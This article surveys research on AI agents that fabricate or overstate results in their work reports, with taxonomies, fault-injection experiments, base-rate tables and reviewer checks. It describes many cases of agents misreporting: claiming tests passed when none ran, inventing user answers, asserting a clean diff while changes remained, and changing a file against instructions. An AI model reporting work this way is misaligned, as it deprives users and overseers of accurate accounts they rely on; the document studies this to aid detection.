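# Signs that an AI agent has fabricated its results, and how reviewers use them

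## What counts as a fabricated result

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, a file editor, a web browser or a database, to complete a task over many steps. It usually ends by writing a report on what it did and found, for a person or another agent. Some of these reports describe tests that never ran, files that do not exist or repairs that do not work. Most research on such reports dates from 2026 and concerns agents that write software or handle customer requests.

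A small invented case shows the parts. A developer asks a coding agent to repair the function that reads dates in a program, and to adjust every piece of code that calls it. The agent's report reads: "Fixed the date parser, updated 12 callers, all tests pass." The software that runs the agent kept this record of the same session:

| Step | Action | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the project for calls to `parse_date` | 12 matches |
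| 2 | Edit `dates.py` | File saved |
| 3–10 | Edit the code at eight of the 12 matches | File saved, eight times |
| 11 | Run the tests with `pytest` | `pytest: command not found` |

Each action here is a tool call: the agent requests it, and the tool, not the model, produces the output. The trace is the record of all the calls and their outputs. A claim is one checkable statement in a report, and this report makes three. The agent did make an edit before reporting that it "fixed the date parser", but nothing in the trace establishes that the edit fixed the fault. It reported that it "updated 12 callers", but its search found 12 and it changed only eight. It had no test results to support "all tests pass", because the test program never started.

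The developer could catch the wrong number without the trace by opening the diff, a line-by-line display of what changed between two versions of a set of files. The diff would show eight altered calls. It would not show whether the tests were run, because running them would not have changed the code.

### Why a report can disagree with the trace

The model generates its report as text, piece by piece, from what is in its context. The context normally includes the outputs of earlier tool calls, which usually shape the report, but nothing in the process ensures that the report matches the trace. In the example, the model had the line "command not found" in its context and still wrote "all tests pass".

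*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's work as a loop. The agent never has direct access to the true state of its surroundings, *s*, so it plans and acts from a belief state, *b*. Its action changes *s*, and it observes only part of the new *s* before revising *b* for the next round. On this description, the agent writes its report from *b*, but the report's truth depends on *s*. The belief state can differ from the true state early in a run, for example because a search returned half the matches or the agent edited the wrong copy of a file, and later steps then build on the mistake.

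An agent can misreport its result even when it has a form to fill in. In AppWorld, a set of test tasks built around simulated email, calendar and payment apps, some agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" into a database field. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared that field with automatic tests of the apps' actual state and found runs in which the agent had written "success" but the tests failed. Advani calls a run a false success when the agent declares the task complete but the state of the system shows that it is not.

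An agent can also fabricate the evidence it describes in its report. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a case in which an agent changed a configuration file against explicit instructions, then claimed that it had undone the change and that the diff was clean, although the changes were still there. A reviewer who opens the diff sees the files themselves, while a sentence about the diff, or terminal output pasted into the report, is more text from the model.

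### Fabrication, overstatement, slips and honest failure

A fabricated result is an action, output or value that an agent reports but never performed, received or derived from valid data. In the example, "all tests pass" is fabricated because no test ran. With a different trace, the same claim could be wrong for a different reason.

Suppose instead that the agent had run only the 14 tests for the date module, out of 212 in the project, and all 14 had passed. The same sentence would then be an overstated claim, because the agent would have done real work but claimed more than that work established.

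Now suppose the whole suite had run and printed "212 passed", but the agent reported 221. This is an honest slip, in which the agent misread or miscopied a real output. "Honest" here means only that the trace shows the true figure, and is not a claim about the model's motives.

The agent might also have written: "Changed the parser and eight of the 12 callers. Could not run the tests because pytest is missing." This is an honest failure, a run in which the agent does not complete the task and says so. The developer knows what remains. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) points out that whoever uses the output next can recover from a failure they know about, but not from one that looks like a result. A customer service agent that admits it cannot apply a change has failed honestly, while one that tells a traveller it has processed a refund when the database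 holds none has fabricated a result. Advani also counts handing the customer to a human as an honest failure.

An answer can count as fabricated even when the agent did the calculation. Kaynar and colleagues deliberately broke tools to see how agents coped. In one run, the fault had cut off half the rows of a table, and the agent added up the rest and reported total revenue of 32,000.00, when the correct answer was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues grade this answer as fabricated because it asserts a wrong value as fact, and the definition above follows them with its condition about valid data. Their fabrication rates therefore include both invented numbers and correct sums on bad data, and the trace is missing a step only when the number was invented.

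False success and honest failure describe whole runs, while fabrication, overstatement and slips describe single claims, so the term for a run doesn't determine the terms for the claims in it. An agent can finish the task and still give a false account of how it checked the work. It can also fail, admit the failure, and get a file name wrong in the same message.

### Confabulation and lying

"Hallucination", the usual word for false output from a language model, covers too much to be useful here. Lin and colleagues stretch it over errors in reasoning, execution, perception, memory and communication. "Confabulation" is closer. In clinical use it means a false account that a person gives with confidence and without meaning to deceive, typically after damage to memory, and *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) describes the classical sense as false narratives that bridge gaps in knowledge.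 (The same paper then reserves the word for something narrower, an answer that stays wrong whatever one changes short of retraining the model. The broad sense is the one meant here.)

Psychologists also describe provoked confabulation, in which people who are asked a question they cannot answer give an answer anyway. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) uses this effect to collect false answers from people. Asking a model for a final report can have much the same effect. If the report requires a test result and there is none, the model may write a sentence that looks like one.

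Calling that sentence a lie requires more evidence. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reserves the word for cases where the model has the true answer and an incentive to give a false one. In its experiments, the researchers supply the incentive by instructing the model to mislead or to play a salesperson who must sell no matter what. A reviewer who has only a report doesn't know whether the model had such an incentive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that separating strategic deception from simpler behaviour means making claims about a model's beliefs and goals, and that for current models there may be no definite answer. It gives the example of a dog that whines at the door when it does not need to go out. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. One way to find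 out is to watch whether it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical. The equivalent test for a language model is a series of runs under altered conditions, which nobody can perform on a single finished report.

Both readings fit the invented example. The model may have lost track of the failed command and ended with the usual sentence, or it may have represented the failure correctly and written the opposite. The trace is the same in either case, and so is the decision, because the developer needs to know whether the tests ran. Al Hasan and Biswas likewise use words such as "deception" to describe patterns in the output and make no claim about intent.

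Some evidence suggests that judgments of outcome are also more consistent than judgments of behaviour. Kaynar and colleagues had two language models sort 216 runs into behavioural categories such as retry loops, drift from the goal and fabrication, and the models agreed on 67%. When the same models only had to compare the final answers with the known truth and label each one correct, fabricated or an honest failure, they agreed on 94%. None of the behavioural categories required the models to judge intent, which would presumably be harder still.

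A reviewer deciding whether to merge a change to a date parser doesn't need to know whether the model intended to deceive, but a company deciding whether to deploy the model has reason to find out. Smith and colleagues note that developers can measure and correct a non-strategic fault without settling what to call it, while a model that deceived strategically might try to defeat countermeasures.

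### The kinds of false claim that users caught

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed classification so far in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They study "unfaithful reporting", which is broader than fabrication and includes any false or unsupported claim an agent makes about its own actions and results. They compared 339 such claims with the records of the work and sorted them into four categories.

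| Category | Claims | Share | What is wrong with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3% | It announces completion or working behaviour that the records do not establish |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | It misdescribes a measurement, an action or the result of a check |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | It gives an unproven cause as fact, or a wrong rule about how software behaves |
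| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | It credits real work or information to the wrong source, object or version |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a claim could carry several labels. Overstated success has three subtypes. In 110 claims, the agent declared something complete while a required part was missing, as with the 12 callers. In another 71, it promised behaviour under a condition that the code did not handle. In the other 56, it treated an intermediate step as proof that the whole thing worked, for example by saying "fixed the date parser" after saving one edit. "All tests pass" would probably go under misreported observations, which include 21 claims where the agent reported a check result that the output did not support.

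These numbers depend heavily on how the claims were found. Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 annotations in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to search logs of real coding sessions for breakdowns between developer and agent. Tang and colleagues counted a breakdown only if the developer objected to it in the conversation. Yang and colleagues then kept a case only if the agent, once challenged, admitted or corrected the claim, which left 395 claims. The records were not enough to determine what had happened in 56 of these, so the final total was 339.

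Each filter may distort the shares. Users challenge only what they notice, and they notice a feature that still fails the first time they try it. A test that never ran stays hidden until someone opens the trace or the code breaks later, and if the code is sound, it may never be discovered. The method therefore probably overcounts overstated success and undercounts invented checks, though Yang and colleagues warn only that it may alter the frequencies. Requiring an admission excludes every case in which the agent stood by its account or the user gave up, and it is hard to guess which way this shifts the shares. The sample also covers a narrow range of models. According to Tang and colleagues, Claude models wrote 94.9% of the annotated responses in SWE-chat, the collection of sessions from which Yang and colleagues drew.

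Even so, wholly invented actions seem to be a small minority of what these users caught. They would fall under misreported action history, a subtype with 13 claims (3.8%), which also includes actions that did happen but at another time or with another effect. If all 56 unsettled claims belonged there too, the subtype would have 69 of 395 claims, about 17%. This calculation accounts only for the last filter, not for claims that no user challenged.

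Forgery is far more prominent in a sample that Al Hasan and Biswas drew from problem reports users had filed on GitHub, the code-hosting site. They confirmed 547 safety failures and labelled 86 as unsupported claims of having done or investigated something, 53 as forged evidence such as fake logs, and 50 as false assurance, where the agent confidently presented flawed or unverified work. Users probably file public complaints about the worst behaviour they meet. The label for unsupported claims is also broad enough to include some that Yang and colleagues would call overstated success. Neither sample shows how common each kind of false claim is in agents' everyday reports.

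Yang and colleagues repeatedly found false claims alongside genuine edits, passing tests and successful code uploads. In one case, 225 tests had passed, but the finished change had gone to the wrong place. Signs of real work therefore don't show that a report is accurate. The agent has usually done some work, so the reviewer has to check whether that work is enough to support each important claim.

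Four warning signs help reviewers decide which claims to ask this question about. The report may say vaguely that a check succeeded, without naming what the agent checked or what the check returned. The trace may contain no command or output that supports a reported result. File paths, counts or version numbers in the report may differ from those in the trace, the diff or the files themselves. The report may also leave out changes the agent made or failures it met, which is the hardest sign to see from the report alone.

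## Why agents report results they did not obtain, and how often

An agent is more likely to report a false result when a tool returns something that looks usable than when the tool fails outright. The main evidence is the broken-tool experiment by Kaynar and colleagues. Two other possible causes have less evidence. Software that condenses a long session can describe an unconfirmed result as confirmed, and training may reward models for sounding as if they have finished the task.

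### What agents do when a tool fails

Kaynar and colleagues wrote 30 tasks that needed two to seven tool calls, such as reading a file, querying a small database or fetching data from a local web server. Each task had an answer that a program could check and a second route to that answer, so an agent could still succeed after its first route failed.

During a run, the agent worked normally until it made one particular call, and the test software then made that call go wrong in one of nine ways. Three of the faults (a timeout, a network error and a locked database) were temporary, and repeating the call had a 50% chance of working. The other six were permanent, so an agent that met one had to find another route or say that it could not finish.

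Four models each took the tests in 525 runs with a fault, for a total of 2,100 runs. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, then graded every final answer as correct, fabricated or an honest failure. The "honest failure" grade also covered runs in which the agent gave no answer, so it includes some agents that stopped without admitting failure.

| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
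| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |
| All four | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

None of the four models was among the strongest of late 2026, so the experiment can't show how those would have done. But it gives a reason not to assume that more capable models fabricate less. Claude Haiku 4.5 found the correct answer almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, mostly because it was less likely to report its failures.

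The kind of fault mattered more than the model:

| What went wrong | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool returned partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Tool returned malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| System denied permission | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Call timed out | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Service demanded a login | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
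| Command ended with an error code | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| File or item not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Partial data led to fabrication far more often than any other fault, at a rate of 38.3%. Kaynar and colleagues group it with malformed output as "partial or misleading" faults, but malformed output led to fabrication only about as often as a denied permission did, so the group's higher rate comes almost entirely from partial data. The 38.3% may understate the effect of partial data, because in 84 of the 307 runs where the fault fired, it changed nothing, for instance because the tool was returning only one row anyway. If all the fabrications came from the 223 runs in which the agent received damaged data, the rate in those runs was about 56%.

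Denying agents a permission mainly reduced how often they answered correctly. They still fabricated results in 15.3% of these runs, but in most of the others they said they could not get the data. So few succeeded partly because the test rules prohibited agents from changing the permission themselves. When Kaynar and colleagues lifted that rule, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from zero to 4.2%.

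Because faults differ in several ways at once, Kaynar and colleagues also ran a comparison in which they broke the same call at the same point and varied only what came back. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, 19.8% after a valid but empty result, and 16.0% after a plain statement that the data was unavailable. Every model fabricated more often after the partial result than after the plain statement, but the size of the gap varied a lot. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs after the partial result and in none after the statement, while the rates for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, were 37% and 33%.

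*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study by the AI research organisation Transluce, describes a very similar case of empty results in real use. In a planning session, an agent was supposed to interview the user and record the answers, but its question tool was broken. All sixteen calls to the tool returned a line saying that the user had answered, but with no answer in it. After each call, the agent named a specific choice that the user had supposedly made. It then saved a file of "decisions" for other agents to follow, and the user asked where the answers had come from.

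### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues call the main cause silent ingestion: the agent accepts faulty data the first time it sees it, without repeating the call or mentioning a problem, and builds its answer on that data. The wrong revenue total described earlier came about in this way:

1. The task asks for the total revenue in a table, and the agent reads the table.
2. The fault cuts off half the rows. The tool returns the rest in the usual way, with no error message.
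3. The agent doesn't check whether any rows are missing. It adds up the ones it has and gets 32,000.00.
4. It reports this as the total "across all rows". The correct total is $48,750.

A reviewer who opens the trace of such a run finds a successful read and a sum that matches the report, with a tool output supporting every figure. To notice the error, the reviewer would have to know how many rows the table really holds, so this kind of false result is much harder to catch than a report of a test that never ran.

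In 554 of the 609 runs (91%) where a call returned partial or malformed data, the agents repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. They repeated it more often in the other 55 runs, but that is too few to show whether another try would have helped.

One might instead expect fabrication at the end of a long struggle, after an agent has repeated a failing call until it has nearly used up its 20 steps. Kaynar and colleagues tested this idea on the six permanent faults by counting how often the agent repeated a call that had visibly failed:

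| Repeats of the failing call | Runs | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 1,322 | 45.1% | 20.7% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 84 | 19.0% | 11.9% | 69.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 10.9% | 7.0% | 82.2% |

Agents that kept trying fabricated less, so a long struggle is a poor explanation for fabrication. But this does not show that retrying makes an agent honest. Partial data arrives without an error message, so it never counts as a visible failure, and runs with that fault fall into the top row of the table almost automatically. That row therefore contains most of the cases where fabrication was likely for another reason. When Kaynar and colleagues looked only at denied permissions and login demands, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

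In one version of the experiment, the agents had to take each step without first writing out their reasoning. They found the correct answer as often as before (45.5%), but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall, and from 38% to 52% on partial data. An agent that writes out its reasoning has a chance to note that a result looks incomplete.

Advani's comparison of eight model families on simulated customer service requests seems to point the other way. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which was trained specifically to reason, had the largest share of false successes among its failures. In those runs it tended to reason that the action must have worked and did not check. The two findings are compatible, because Kaynar and colleagues took reasoning away from the same four models, whereas Advani compared models that also differ in many other ways. Reasoning can help an agent notice a problem, but a long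 chain of reasoning in a trace is no evidence that the agent checked anything.

Instructions helped only with faults that the agent could notice. When Kaynar and colleagues added a sentence telling the agent to report missing data and never make up a value, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall. It fell from 15% to 6% when the agent was denied permission, but went from 38% to 40% when the data was partial. An agent can't report missing data if it hasn't noticed the gap. A separate monitoring program also helped least with partial data.

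All these rates come from runs in which somebody deliberately broke a tool. The experiment doesn't measure how often real tools return incomplete data without an error, so its results can't establish how much silent ingestion contributes to false reports in ordinary work.

### Results carried over from an interrupted session

Agents can also inherit a false result from a summary of earlier work. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so some coding agents replace the earlier part of a long session with a summary, a process called compaction. The agent continues from the summary, and a later session may start from it too, often with no other record of what happened.

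*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) reports a case from 11 July 2026 involving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The user asked it to run a script that sent a series of queries to an outside service and saved the replies in a file. The first two queries appeared to succeed and their results showed up in the terminal, but then the script hit a time limit and the system stopped it before it had saved anything. The script returned exit code 143, which means it received an order to stop, instead of the 0 that a program returns when it ends normally.

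The summary nevertheless listed both queries as completed, with their results, and left out the exit code. A new session, running a different version of the model, took the two results as confirmed data. So did a separate chat session when the user mentioned them there. When the user finally opened the output file, it contained 11 failed attempts and no successful ones. (The stopped script had saved nothing, so those 11 entries presumably came from another run.)

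The paper's title refers to fabricated results, which is a little strong for the first step. The two results had appeared on the screen, but the summary falsely said they were complete and safely stored, which is an overstated claim by the definitions used here. The consequences for a reviewer are much the same, though, because the second session could repeat the claim in its report with nothing in its own context to contradict it, and that session's trace would contain no query.

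This is one well-described incident, so it shows that such a failure can happen but not how often. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* lists three more failures from the same two days, including a database update that had silently failed for twenty days while the model reported that the system was working. In those three, the agent relied on whatever was in its context, but none involved an interrupted command that a summary had recorded as finished. All four failures came from a single user, and Anthropic has not published enough about its compaction method for an outsider to say whether the omission was a design choice or an accident.

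### Whether training rewards the appearance of success

Neither cause explains why a model would write "all tests pass" when the last line in its context shows that the test program is missing. A common hypothesis is that the model learned to do this in training. Training rewards answers that score well, and if the scores depend on whether the work looks finished, a model may learn to make unfinished work look finished.

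Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 real coding sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Between February 2025 and April 2026, these episodes became rarer relative to the number of user messages, but the share involving inaccurate self-reporting grew, while the share involving faulty code shrank. As one explanation, they suggest that training may reward working code and answers that announce completion, because honest reporting is harder to score.

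The trend is weaker support than it first appears, because a growing share of a shrinking total doesn't necessarily mean more false reports. Tang and colleagues also looked separately at sessions in code editors and on the command line, and found no statistically significant rise in inaccurate self-reporting in either group. Inaccurate self-reporting accounts for a larger share of episodes on the command line (26.7%) than in editors (20.4%), and command-line sessions are concentrated in the later months, so some of the rise may reflect a change in how people use agents.

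Yang and colleagues describe two cases from earlier research that give more direct evidence that scoring can teach a model to write reassuring text, though neither involves an agent reporting on its own work. In Qwen-AgentWorld, a model learned to predict what an agent's tools would return, and another model scored the predictions. The first model began to add assurances of success to its predictions. Its scores rose, but its predictions didn't become more accurate. In SALMON, an assistant began ending its answers with a note on how helpful or perfect they were, until the researchers added a rule against it. Whether such tricks work depends on the scorer. Yang and colleagues also mention a test in which persuasive stock responses that contained nothing about the task won less than 1% of comparisons when GPT-4 was the judge.

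Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, collected similar explanations from people in the field. Aditya Singhal, who works on agents at Amazon, said that the people who grade answers during training tend to prefer long ones because they look thorough. Long answers are expensive, so developers push models to be brief, and a model pushed too far does less than the user asked without saying so. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, also pointed to pressure to save computing power. These are informed opinions, and Nolan reports no measurements to support them.

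The cases in the article are consistent with the hypothesis but do not prove it. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that Codex, its coding agent, sometimes claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks, including a change to code that did not exist. A user gave Claude Code 80 files to check and received a report on all 80, although the agent had opened only 11. This story reached Nolan's magazine through the computer scientist Stuart Russell, not from the user. A model that had learned to skip work and claim credit for it would behave this way, but so would a model that had lost track of which files it had opened.

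To test the training hypothesis properly, researchers would need to train two copies of the same model, reward only one for accurate reports, and compare their later reports. The hypothesis is plausible, and training may well be the most important of the three causes, but without such a comparison the evidence is indirect.

### How often reports are false

To judge how far to trust a report before looking for warning signs, a reader needs the base rate, which is the share of all reports that are false. Published figures range from 0.1% to more than 90%, and they measure quite different things.

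Yang and colleagues come closest to measuring a true base rate. They drew 500 sessions at random from the public SWE-chat collection and took one complete report from each session that had one. They then removed texts that were not reports on work or that they couldn't classify, which left 435. One researcher compared each report's claims with the record of the work that came before it, and a second verified the result. They counted a claim as false only if it conflicted with the record or went clearly beyond it, not merely because the agent had run no test.

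Transluce looked for a narrower problem it calls severe overselling. It used a language model to search whole sessions for statements that would mislead a reasonable user about the state of the work. A case was severe only if the agent's conduct was flagrant, as with the invented interview answers, or the consequences were serious, such as untested code going live. Transluce then used a second model to argue against each severe verdict and filter out false alarms.

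Advani counted the failed runs in which the agent claimed success. Most of the data comes from 9,876 simulated customer service conversations about airlines, retail and telecoms. A program checked whether each conversation had ended with the right entries in the database. Further data comes from AppWorld's simulated personal apps.

The last figure in the table comes from a much smaller test by an independent developer, who gave a web-browsing agent four short tasks and ran each one 20 times with Mistral Small and 20 times with gpt-oss-120b. After every run, a program checked whether the page met a condition that the agent had never seen.

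| Source | What it counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one false or unsupported claim | 435 reports by coding agents | 37.2% (162) |
| Transluce | Sessions with severe overselling | 4,788 SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |
| Transluce | Sessions with severe overselling | 3,627 of its own coding sessions | 0.1% |
| Tang and colleagues | Episodes involving an inaccurate self-report | 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected | 22.6% |
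| Kaynar and colleagues | Fabricated final answers | 2,100 runs with a broken tool | 17.3% |
| Advani, airline | False successes | 393 failed runs | 45% |
| Advani, retail | False successes | 895 failed runs | 47–48% |
| Advani, telecoms | False successes | 442 failed runs | 3% (15) |
| Advani, AppWorld | False successes | 1,879 failed runs in which the agent stated an outcome | 75.8% (1,425) |
| Independent browser test | False successes | 96 unsuccessful runs, from 160 in total | 95% (91) |

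Transluce's study of 8,600 sessions found a rate of about 1% across public and non-public sessions combined. Transluce summarizes the result as around 2%, but that figure reflects only the public sessions, where the rate was 1.8%.

### Why the figures differ so much

Much of the variation in reported rates comes from using different denominators. Advani's 45% and 48% are shares of failed runs, and most runs succeeded. As a share of all runs, false successes were about 10% in the airline and retail tasks together (about 600 of 5,826) and 6% across all three customer service domains (616 of 9,876). The share of failed runs is useful to a reviewer who already knows that a task failed, but a reviewer assessing a new report needs the share of all runs.

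Yang and colleagues and Transluce both studied SWE-chat but arrived at 37.2% and 1.8%, mainly because they differed on how bad a claim had to be to count. Yang and colleagues counted reports and Transluce counted sessions, but this matters little because Yang and colleagues took only one report from each session. Transluce gives the example of an agent that listed a new menu link under "Verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. The agent had written the link and the site had deployed successfully, so the claim was probably true, and the user could check it at a glance. Transluce counts this as overselling but not as severe, so the 1.8% excludes it. A researcher looking for any claim that went beyond the evidence would probably include it.

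A single false claim puts a report among the 37.2%, and most reports make several claims. Yang and colleagues could determine whether 2,356 claims in 409 of the reports were true or false, which is nearly six per report. The rate is lower when counted by claim. Yang and colleagues also tested an automatic detector on these claims, and its accuracy figures imply that about 480 of them, or roughly one in five, were false. Of the 162 reports with a false claim, 100 had more than one and 57 had three or more, so a reviewer who finds one false claim in a report has good reason to check the others.

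Neither Tang and colleagues' figure nor Kaynar and colleagues' is a base rate, because both studies measured what happens after something has already gone wrong. Tang and colleagues' figure does help show how much users miss. Yang and colleagues started their earlier collection of admitted false claims with 1,221 episodes of inaccurate self-reporting, apparently all those that Tang and colleagues had found in SWE-chat's 5,785 sessions. Developers therefore objected to a false report in at most 21% of sessions, even if every episode came from a different session. In the random sample, checking one report per session found a false claim in about a third of sessions. The search for objections missed some cases, but many false claims seem to have passed without comment.

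In the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently, false successes fell to 3% of failures. Agents may make fewer false claims when someone else can see the result. Advani presents this only as an observation, because the 3% comes from 15 cases in a single domain that differs from the other two in more than one way. The share of failures that ended in a false success also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Advani identified false successes by looking for typical phrases in the agent's closing message, and a fifth of the failures fitted neither category. If all of those were false successes, the overall share would be 56% rather than 36%.

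The two highest figures come from narrow selections. For AppWorld, Advani left out every run in which the agent stopped without stating an outcome. That makes sense in a study of false statements, but it raises the percentage. The models tested, GPT-4o and others of its time, are also old by the standards of 2026. The browser test had only four tasks. Both models always completed one, a simple login. They often failed the other three but never reported a failure. They claimed success in 91 runs and ran out of steps in the remaining five.

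The developer who ran the browser test also found an exception. When the test program deliberately logged Mistral Small out halfway through the task, the agent reported this in 18 of 20 runs. It could see that the login page had come back. This agrees with the experiment on broken tools, where agents mostly reported that permission had been denied but often missed that a table had been truncated. The browser test was small, and one person designed, ran and checked it.

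The 37.2% from Yang and colleagues is the most relevant number for a reviewer deciding whether to accept a coding agent's report, provided that the reviewer cares about small errors as well as large ones. But it describes users who chose to publish their sessions, almost all of whom used Claude models. Rates can differ widely between groups. Transluce applied the same method to the public sessions and its own, and found severe overselling about 18 times as often in the public ones.

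## Vague confirmations of success

An agent may end its report with "Done", "You're all set" or "Everything works as expected". These sentences sound like results, but a reviewer can't tell from them what to test. "Everything", for example, could mean the one function that the agent edited or the whole program.

### Turning a vague sentence into a checkable claim

Yang and colleagues describe a coding agent asked to let users of a web page pick a domain from a dropdown list. The agent updated a form component called `IpMappingForm` and the server code behind it, and the project then built without errors. The agent reported, "All changes are in place." But the page also had separate inline controls for adding and editing entries, and both still used plain text boxes.

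The build was real, but it could not have revealed the problem, because the old text boxes were valid code and compiled. The agent also reported "all changes" without listing them, so the developer had nothing to compare with the request. Yang and colleagues recommend that a claim of completion state what it covers, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and what remains unverified. If the build was the agent's only check, it could have given the developer a reason to open the page by writing: "Replaced the text box with a dropdown in `IpMappingForm` and updated the backend to match. The project builds. I have not opened the page or looked for other places where users enter a domain."

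Three more cases from the same study allow a similar rewrite. In the first, the agent was working on a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into a project. In the second, it ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors and formatting faults. In the third, it was repairing a plugin for OpenCode, a coding tool.

| What the agent wrote | What it had done | A checkable version |
|---|---|---|
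| "Done" | Merged the changes, passed 225 tests and pushed the result to a branch that the pull request did not use | "Merged the changes and pushed them to a new branch in the main repository. 225 provider tests pass. I have not checked that the pull request shows the merge." |
| "All clean" | Ran Biome but kept only the summary lines of its output | "Biome checked 236 files and applied no fixes. I kept only its summary lines, so I have not seen whether it listed any errors." |
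| The plugin "should start normally" | Started the plugin by itself, with a stand-in for OpenCode's real services | "The plugin starts in 19 ms by itself, with a mock client. I have not tried starting it inside OpenCode." |

The third rewrite follows one by Yang and colleagues. In all three cases, the last sentence of the rewrite points to where the problem turned up. The pull request still showed conflicts, a later check found a formatting error, and the plugin hung as soon as the user tried it.

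The agent with the dropdown task may not have known about the inline controls, in which case it couldn't have listed them as unchecked. Naming the component it changed would still have helped, because the developer knows the page and could have spotted what was missing. Yang and colleagues offer their advice as a design proposal and have not tested whether it changes what reviewers decide.

### Whether wording predicts a false report

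Vague wording makes a claim harder to check, but not more likely to be false. The best evidence on whether wording is related to truth comes from Advani's study of how customer service agents end their conversations.

Advani took the 1,730 runs in which the agent had failed and searched each closing message for two sets of phrases. The first set covered claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "you're all set", and the second covered admissions of failure and handovers to a human, such as "I cannot" and "unable to process". Advani labelled a run a false success if its message matched only the first set (616 runs), an honest failure if it matched only the second (753), and ambiguous if it matched both or neither (361). In a check of 200 runs, human labels agreed with the phrase labels 91.5% of the time. That sample left out the ambiguous runs, so the figure doesn't apply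 to about a fifth of the failures.

Advani then trained several classifiers to tell the 616 false successes from 8,146 runs in which the agent had completed the task. The simplest one counts the words and two-word phrases in a closing message, gives less weight to those that appear in most messages, and adds up a learned score for each. Advani measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random false report a higher score than a random true one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. On tasks outside its training data, the word-count classifier reached 0.85. A more complex method, a neural network with 184 million parameters, did no better, at 0.83.

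This result may be circular. Advani used completion phrases to identify the false successes, so all of them contain such a phrase, but included true successes regardless of what their closing messages said. A classifier could therefore score well by detecting the phrases, even if it had learned nothing about whether the claims were true. "Has been" and "successfully" were the two most important features in one of the classifiers.

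Advani used three controls to address this. The first was to remove the 30 most influential words and phrases, many of which were also in the labelling patterns, and retrain the classifier. Its AUROC barely changed, from 0.940 to 0.939. This is only partly reassuring, because the classifier used more than 1,800 features, and words that usually appear near "successfully" can predict the label in its place.

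The second control removed the whole closing message. A classifier trained on the rest of the conversation scored 0.924, compared with 0.934 for one trained on the closing message alone. If the classifier had only been reproducing the labels, it should have done much worse without the text the labels came from.

But this result also makes it less clear that the classifier had learned wording. The masking test split the data randomly, so runs of the same task could appear in both training and testing, and the figures for the closing message are close to the scores from that split. Some tasks are harder than others, so a classifier may learn to use names and items to recognise the tasks that agents usually fail. The classifier that scored 0.940 on the random split scored only 0.825 on new tasks, which suggests that it had relied partly on recognising familiar tasks.

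The third control used AppWorld, where the labels came from the agents' database entries and the classifier saw only the sequence of calls to the apps. The classifier still reached 0.953 on new tasks. False successes often had many calls that read data and none that changed it, while agents that admitted failure had often tried the same change several times. Neither the labels nor the classifier's input included text from a closing message, so this control removes the circularity, but it can't show that wording reveals a false report. It also compared false successes with honest failures, whereas a reviewer needs to tell false successes from true ones.

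Together, the controls make it unlikely that the result is just a product of the labelling. A moderate signal remains in the text of customer service conversations, but it depends heavily on the setting. When Advani trained the word-count classifier on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the other way round, its average AUROC was only 0.70. A list of suspicious phrases from one company might therefore be of little use at another, and even less useful for reports by coding agents.

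The phrases also don't measure vagueness. "Your refund of $245 has been processed" matches the completion pattern, although it names an action and an amount. Advani found a pattern in confident claims of completion, some of them specific, so the study doesn't show that vague reports are more often false.

### Short true reports and detailed false ones

Agents that have done the work often describe it in the same words as agents that haven't. An agent that has issued a refund will also write that the refund "has been processed", and a coding agent that has renamed one file, as asked, can write "Done" without omitting anything important. Half of the 10% of runs that Advani's detector scored as most suspicious were true successes. This was still a large improvement on chance, since only about 7% of the runs in the comparison were false successes.

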